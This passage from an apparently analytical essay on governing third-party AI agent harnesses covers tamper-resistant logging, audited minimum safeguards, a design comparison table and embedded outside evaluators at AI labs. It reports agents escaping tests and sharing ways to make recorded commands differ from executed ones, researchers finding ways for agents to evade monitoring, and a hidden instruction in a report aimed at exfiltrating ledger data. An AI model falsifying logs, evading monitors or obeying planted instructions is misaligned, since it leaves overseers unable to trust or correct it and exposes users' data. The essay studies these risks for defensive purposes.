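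A log in a standard format can still be false, because an agent that can disable an approval may also be able to leave that change out of the log. After OpenAI's models broke out of their tests in July 2026, outside investigators found that agents had shared ways of making the recorded commands differ from the ones that ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such falsifications, all small in scale. OpenAI was running those agents itself, so a vendor's own infrastructure doesn't guarantee a reliable log either.

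Gertler and colleagues therefore want the records written outside the agent's reach and compared with independent observations of the settings. They suggest that large buyers could require harness descriptions in their contracts, and that benchmark operators could require them for inclusion in rankings. These requirements might persuade commercial developers, but they cannot make criminals use a harness that keeps good records.

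### Minimum safeguards, with an audit

A vendor worried about weak third-party harnesses could set a minimum standard and have someone check that harnesses meet it. No large vendor appears to have a general scheme of this kind in 2026.

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published by the network company Cloudflare, describes some controls that a standard could include. A harness would reject any tool call that the task's rules didn't explicitly allow. The agent's credentials would expire with the task, and a separate control on network traffic would limit the damage if the harness failed.

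Silverlock also proposes removing permissions after an agent reads sensitive data. In one example, an agent collects a payment report from an outside processor every night, compares it with two company ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. Once it has read the ledgers, it can no longer contact the processor or an outside support service, but it can still send the finance team its summary. An attacker who had hidden an instruction in the report would have fewer ways to get the ledger data out. Silverlock gives no attack rates for this design, but the design does not require the harness and the model to come from the same company.

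An auditor would also need agreed tests, and the Frontier Model Forum says many agent security problems still lack standard ones. The Forum describes the harness as a natural place for logging and enforcement. Yet its outline of responsibilities gives specific tasks to model developers and companies deploying agents, while defining harness providers without giving them any.

HarnessSecurity-Bench could be a starting point. It exposed serious gaps in vendors' own harnesses, so those harnesses should have to pass the same audit as everyone else's.

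Enforcing the standard would be harder. An auditor can approve one version of an open-source harness, but a user can change it and keep the old name. The audit would mostly protect honest users and employers, and its cost could fall heavily on small developers. A vendor could follow Google's example and keep a way for unapproved harnesses to connect, perhaps with stricter server checks.

### Comparing the designs

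The entries for displacement and competition in this table are estimates based on the cases above, because nobody has measured the designs side by side.

| Design | Seeing | Judging | Stopping | Displacement risk | Cost to competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement | Whole sessions, with gaps on the user's machine | Session context, but no published gain over the API | Local and server controls | High if the API closes, lower for subscriptions | High |
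| User and session labels | Links between requests, if the labels are honest | Better for tasks split across sessions | Can suspend one user | Low | Low |
| Server checks on every channel | Prompts, outputs and reported results | Same classifiers for every harness | Can refuse the next request | Low, unless false alarms are common | Low |
| Identity-based access | Who is asking | Helps separate defenders from attackers | Can withhold risky abilities | Moderate | Low, if approval is fair |
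| Embedded vendor harness | Like confinement, without the outer program's plan | Like confinement | Like confinement | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hosted agents | Nearly all work inside the vendor's sandbox | Fullest context, except for outside tools | Can stop commands in the sandbox | Low while optional | Low while optional |
| Shared records | Comparable logs for employers and auditors | Mainly helps investigations | Nothing directly | Low | Low |
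| Audited safeguards | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard | Local controls in approved harnesses | Low if others stay usable | Moderate |

A vendor can combine labels, server checks and identity-based access, which require little change to a third-party harness and cover most of what a vendor can do about misuse. These measures don't let the vendor fix the harness's permission checks or ensure that its sandbox is on. An audit could help with both, but more slowly than an update to the vendor's own harness.

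If the API stays open, the vendor can also monitor users more closely without first making them switch to its own harness. Some users will still leave if the new checks are intrusive, so the vendor has to count departures under these designs too.

### Outsiders inside the vendor

Like confinement, all of these designs leave the vendor in charge of much of the evidence about how well they work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

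OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's earlier work at OpenAI shows why this kind of access is useful. A researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders who saw only the company's public description of its monitoring would probably not have found that gap.

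METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it concluded from examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These reviews covered the vendors' own agents and risk claims and didn't compare harnesses. An embedded assessor could compare detection rates in Codex and in a third-party harness on the API, but OpenAI would have to include that comparison in the assessor's agreed scope.
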